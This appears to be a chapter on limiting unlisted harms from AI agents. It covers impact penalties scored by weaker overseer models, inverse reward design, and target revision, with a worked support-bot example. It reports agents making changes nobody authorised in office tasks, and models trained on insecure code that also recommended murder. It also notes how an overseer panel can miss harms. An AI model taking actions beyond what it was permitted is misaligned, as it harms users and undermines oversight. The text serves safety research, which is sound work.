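Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility preservation to language models. Several weaker models, called overseers, score each action the agent might take. The penalty is the total difference between their scores for that action and their scores for a cautious baseline action. The agent chooses the action with the highest

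usefulness − λ × penalty

and λ changes after every action. With a target of 10% violations and the step size they used, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.01. The two balance when one action in ten is a violation.

They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. The table shows average results from ten 100-step runs of one game.

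| Setting | Avoidable violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the most cautious action | 0% | 35.0 |

Avoiding about the first 40% of the violations did not lower the reward, but getting them down to 6.2% lowered it by about a quarter. The rewards varied a lot between runs, so these estimates are rough.

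The test shows that the method can hold listed harms near a chosen rate, but it gives little evidence about unlisted ones. Each overseer looked for one named kind of wrongdoing, such as dishonesty or unfairness, and the baseline was the action with the fewest listed violations. Sonnet 4.5 also counted the violations, so the player and the judge may have overlooked the same harms. Overman and Bayati add that the method controls a long-run rate and is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

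A simpler option is to list what an agent may do instead of what it may not. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions software that gives each action only the access it needs and other software that blocks actions that are hard to reverse.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) lists the changes the user authorised in each of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and tickets, and counts any other change as a side effect. Across 11 models, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorised change. Of the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included one, and a test of success alone would have passed them. In one kind of task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email and the agent also comments on a linked internal ticket.

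A list of permitted changes would suit the support bot's actions, since there are only four kinds. It would do little to limit errors in the bot's replies, because sending a reply is always permitted, even when the tax advice in it is wrong.

### Treating the target as evidence

A target also gives some information about what its designers want, even where it is incomplete. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *inverse reward design*, in which a system treats its stated reward as evidence about the goal. By Bayes' rule,

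P(goal | stated target) ∝ P(stated target | goal) × P(goal)

The key assumption is that designers choose a target that works well in the situations they have in mind. The target may be a poor guide in other situations.

Suppose managers reward a bot for closing tickets and say nothing about refunds. They may not mind refunds, or they may mind a great deal but never have imagined the bot giving any. If no refunds came up in their tests, they would have chosen the same target either way, so the target is no evidence of which is true. If the bot started with even odds, it should keep them. Say closing a ticket with an undeserved refund is worth 1 if the managers don't mind and −5 if they do, while handing the ticket to a human is worth 0.2 in both cases. The refund is worth −2 on average, so the bot should hand over the ticket.

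The evidence would be stronger if the managers had watched the bot give refunds in tests and kept the target anyway. If managers who mind refunds would keep the target only 10% of the time after seeing this, and those who don't mind would always keep it, then starting from even odds, the chance that these managers don't mind is 91% (1/1.1).

This method can prevent harm in situations the designers never considered, but only if the system recognises that something important might be at stake. The bot can only be unsure about things it represents, which include refunds but may not include the engineers' knowledge of faults. A bot that treats everything unfamiliar as possibly harmful avoids this problem, but it might hand over most of its tickets. The inference can also go wrong if the managers chose closed tickets as its target because they were easy to count, rather than because the target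 had worked well.

### Revising the target often

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who proved that optimising an incomplete target can be arbitrarily bad, also worked out when revising the target prevents this.

Under their Theorem 3, designers should include the outcomes with the highest sensitivities, meaning those where an extra unit of the shared resource adds the most utility. Close to the current state, any rise in this target is then a real improvement, as long as the system is *efficient*, meaning that it lowers an unlisted outcome only to free up resources for the target.

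In the recommender example, revenue and engagement start at 1, while diversity and well-being start at 7. Revenue and engagement have the highest sensitivities, so they are the right target at first. If they had started at 7 and the others at 1, targeting them would have done harm from the first step.

Proposition 4 covers how often to revise. The improvement is guaranteed if

speed of change × time between revisions < distance over which the target is safe

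If the target is safe for two units of change and the system moves half a unit per week, the designers have just under four weeks to revise the target. If better training makes the system move two units per day, they have less than a day. Managers can slow the change, for example with a staged release, instead of revising the target more often.

The designers could also combine revision with a strict limit on impact, holding everything outside the current target constant. If the target is revenue and engagement, the service can't improve, because it is already using its whole budget. But the designers can pair the most sensitive outcome with the least sensitive one. Targeting revenue and diversity moves both to 5 and raises total utility from 16 to 18. Targeting engagement and well-being next raises it to 20, the best possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure always leads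 to a best state in their model.

However, the designers have to know how sensitive utility is to every outcome, even one as hard to measure as well-being, and they can't rank an outcome that nobody has thought of. Frequent revision helps with unforeseen outcomes mainly because it gives people regular chances to notice them while they are small.

Efficiency is also a strong assumption. Without it, a system might destroy an unlisted outcome for a tiny gain on the target, and the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch the system off immediately. Emergent misalignment looks more like this kind of loss than like a trade-off. The models that Betley and colleagues trained to write insecure code also recommended murder, which did not make them better at writing insecure code.

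### What each method assumes about unlisted harms

The delay in fault reports, which nobody foresaw, makes a useful test.

| Method | Assumption about unlisted harms | Would it reduce the delay in fault reports? |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker incentives | They grow with the strength of the reward | Partly, because agents would still see more tickets |
| Early stopping | Together they put the goal within a known angle of the target | Partly, if the managers chose a large enough angle |
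| Quantiliser | They are rare among ordinary actions | No, because each reply is ordinary |
| Impact penalty | They show up in whatever the penalty measures | Only if it measures what the engineers know |
| Inverse reward design | The system can recognise that they might matter | Only if the bot considers that passing on faults might be part of its job |
| Frequent revision | They grow slowly enough for someone to notice | Yes, if someone asks the engineers in time |

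Quantilisers do badly here because they limit individual actions, whereas this harm comes from thousands of individually acceptable replies. For a sudden harm, such as a leaked invoice, a quantiliser would help much more than a monthly review. It therefore makes sense to combine a limit on each action with a limit on overall change.

For example, the managers could cap the reward and let the bot choose from at most 20 drafts, so that this selection makes no reply more than 20 times as likely as it would be in a single draft. They could also send a random 30% of tickets straight to human agents for the first three months, then review the target. If ten customers reported the same fault in one morning, there would be an 85% chance that at least two reached an agent. However, a bot that closes 70% of the tickets it receives would then close only 49% of all tickets.
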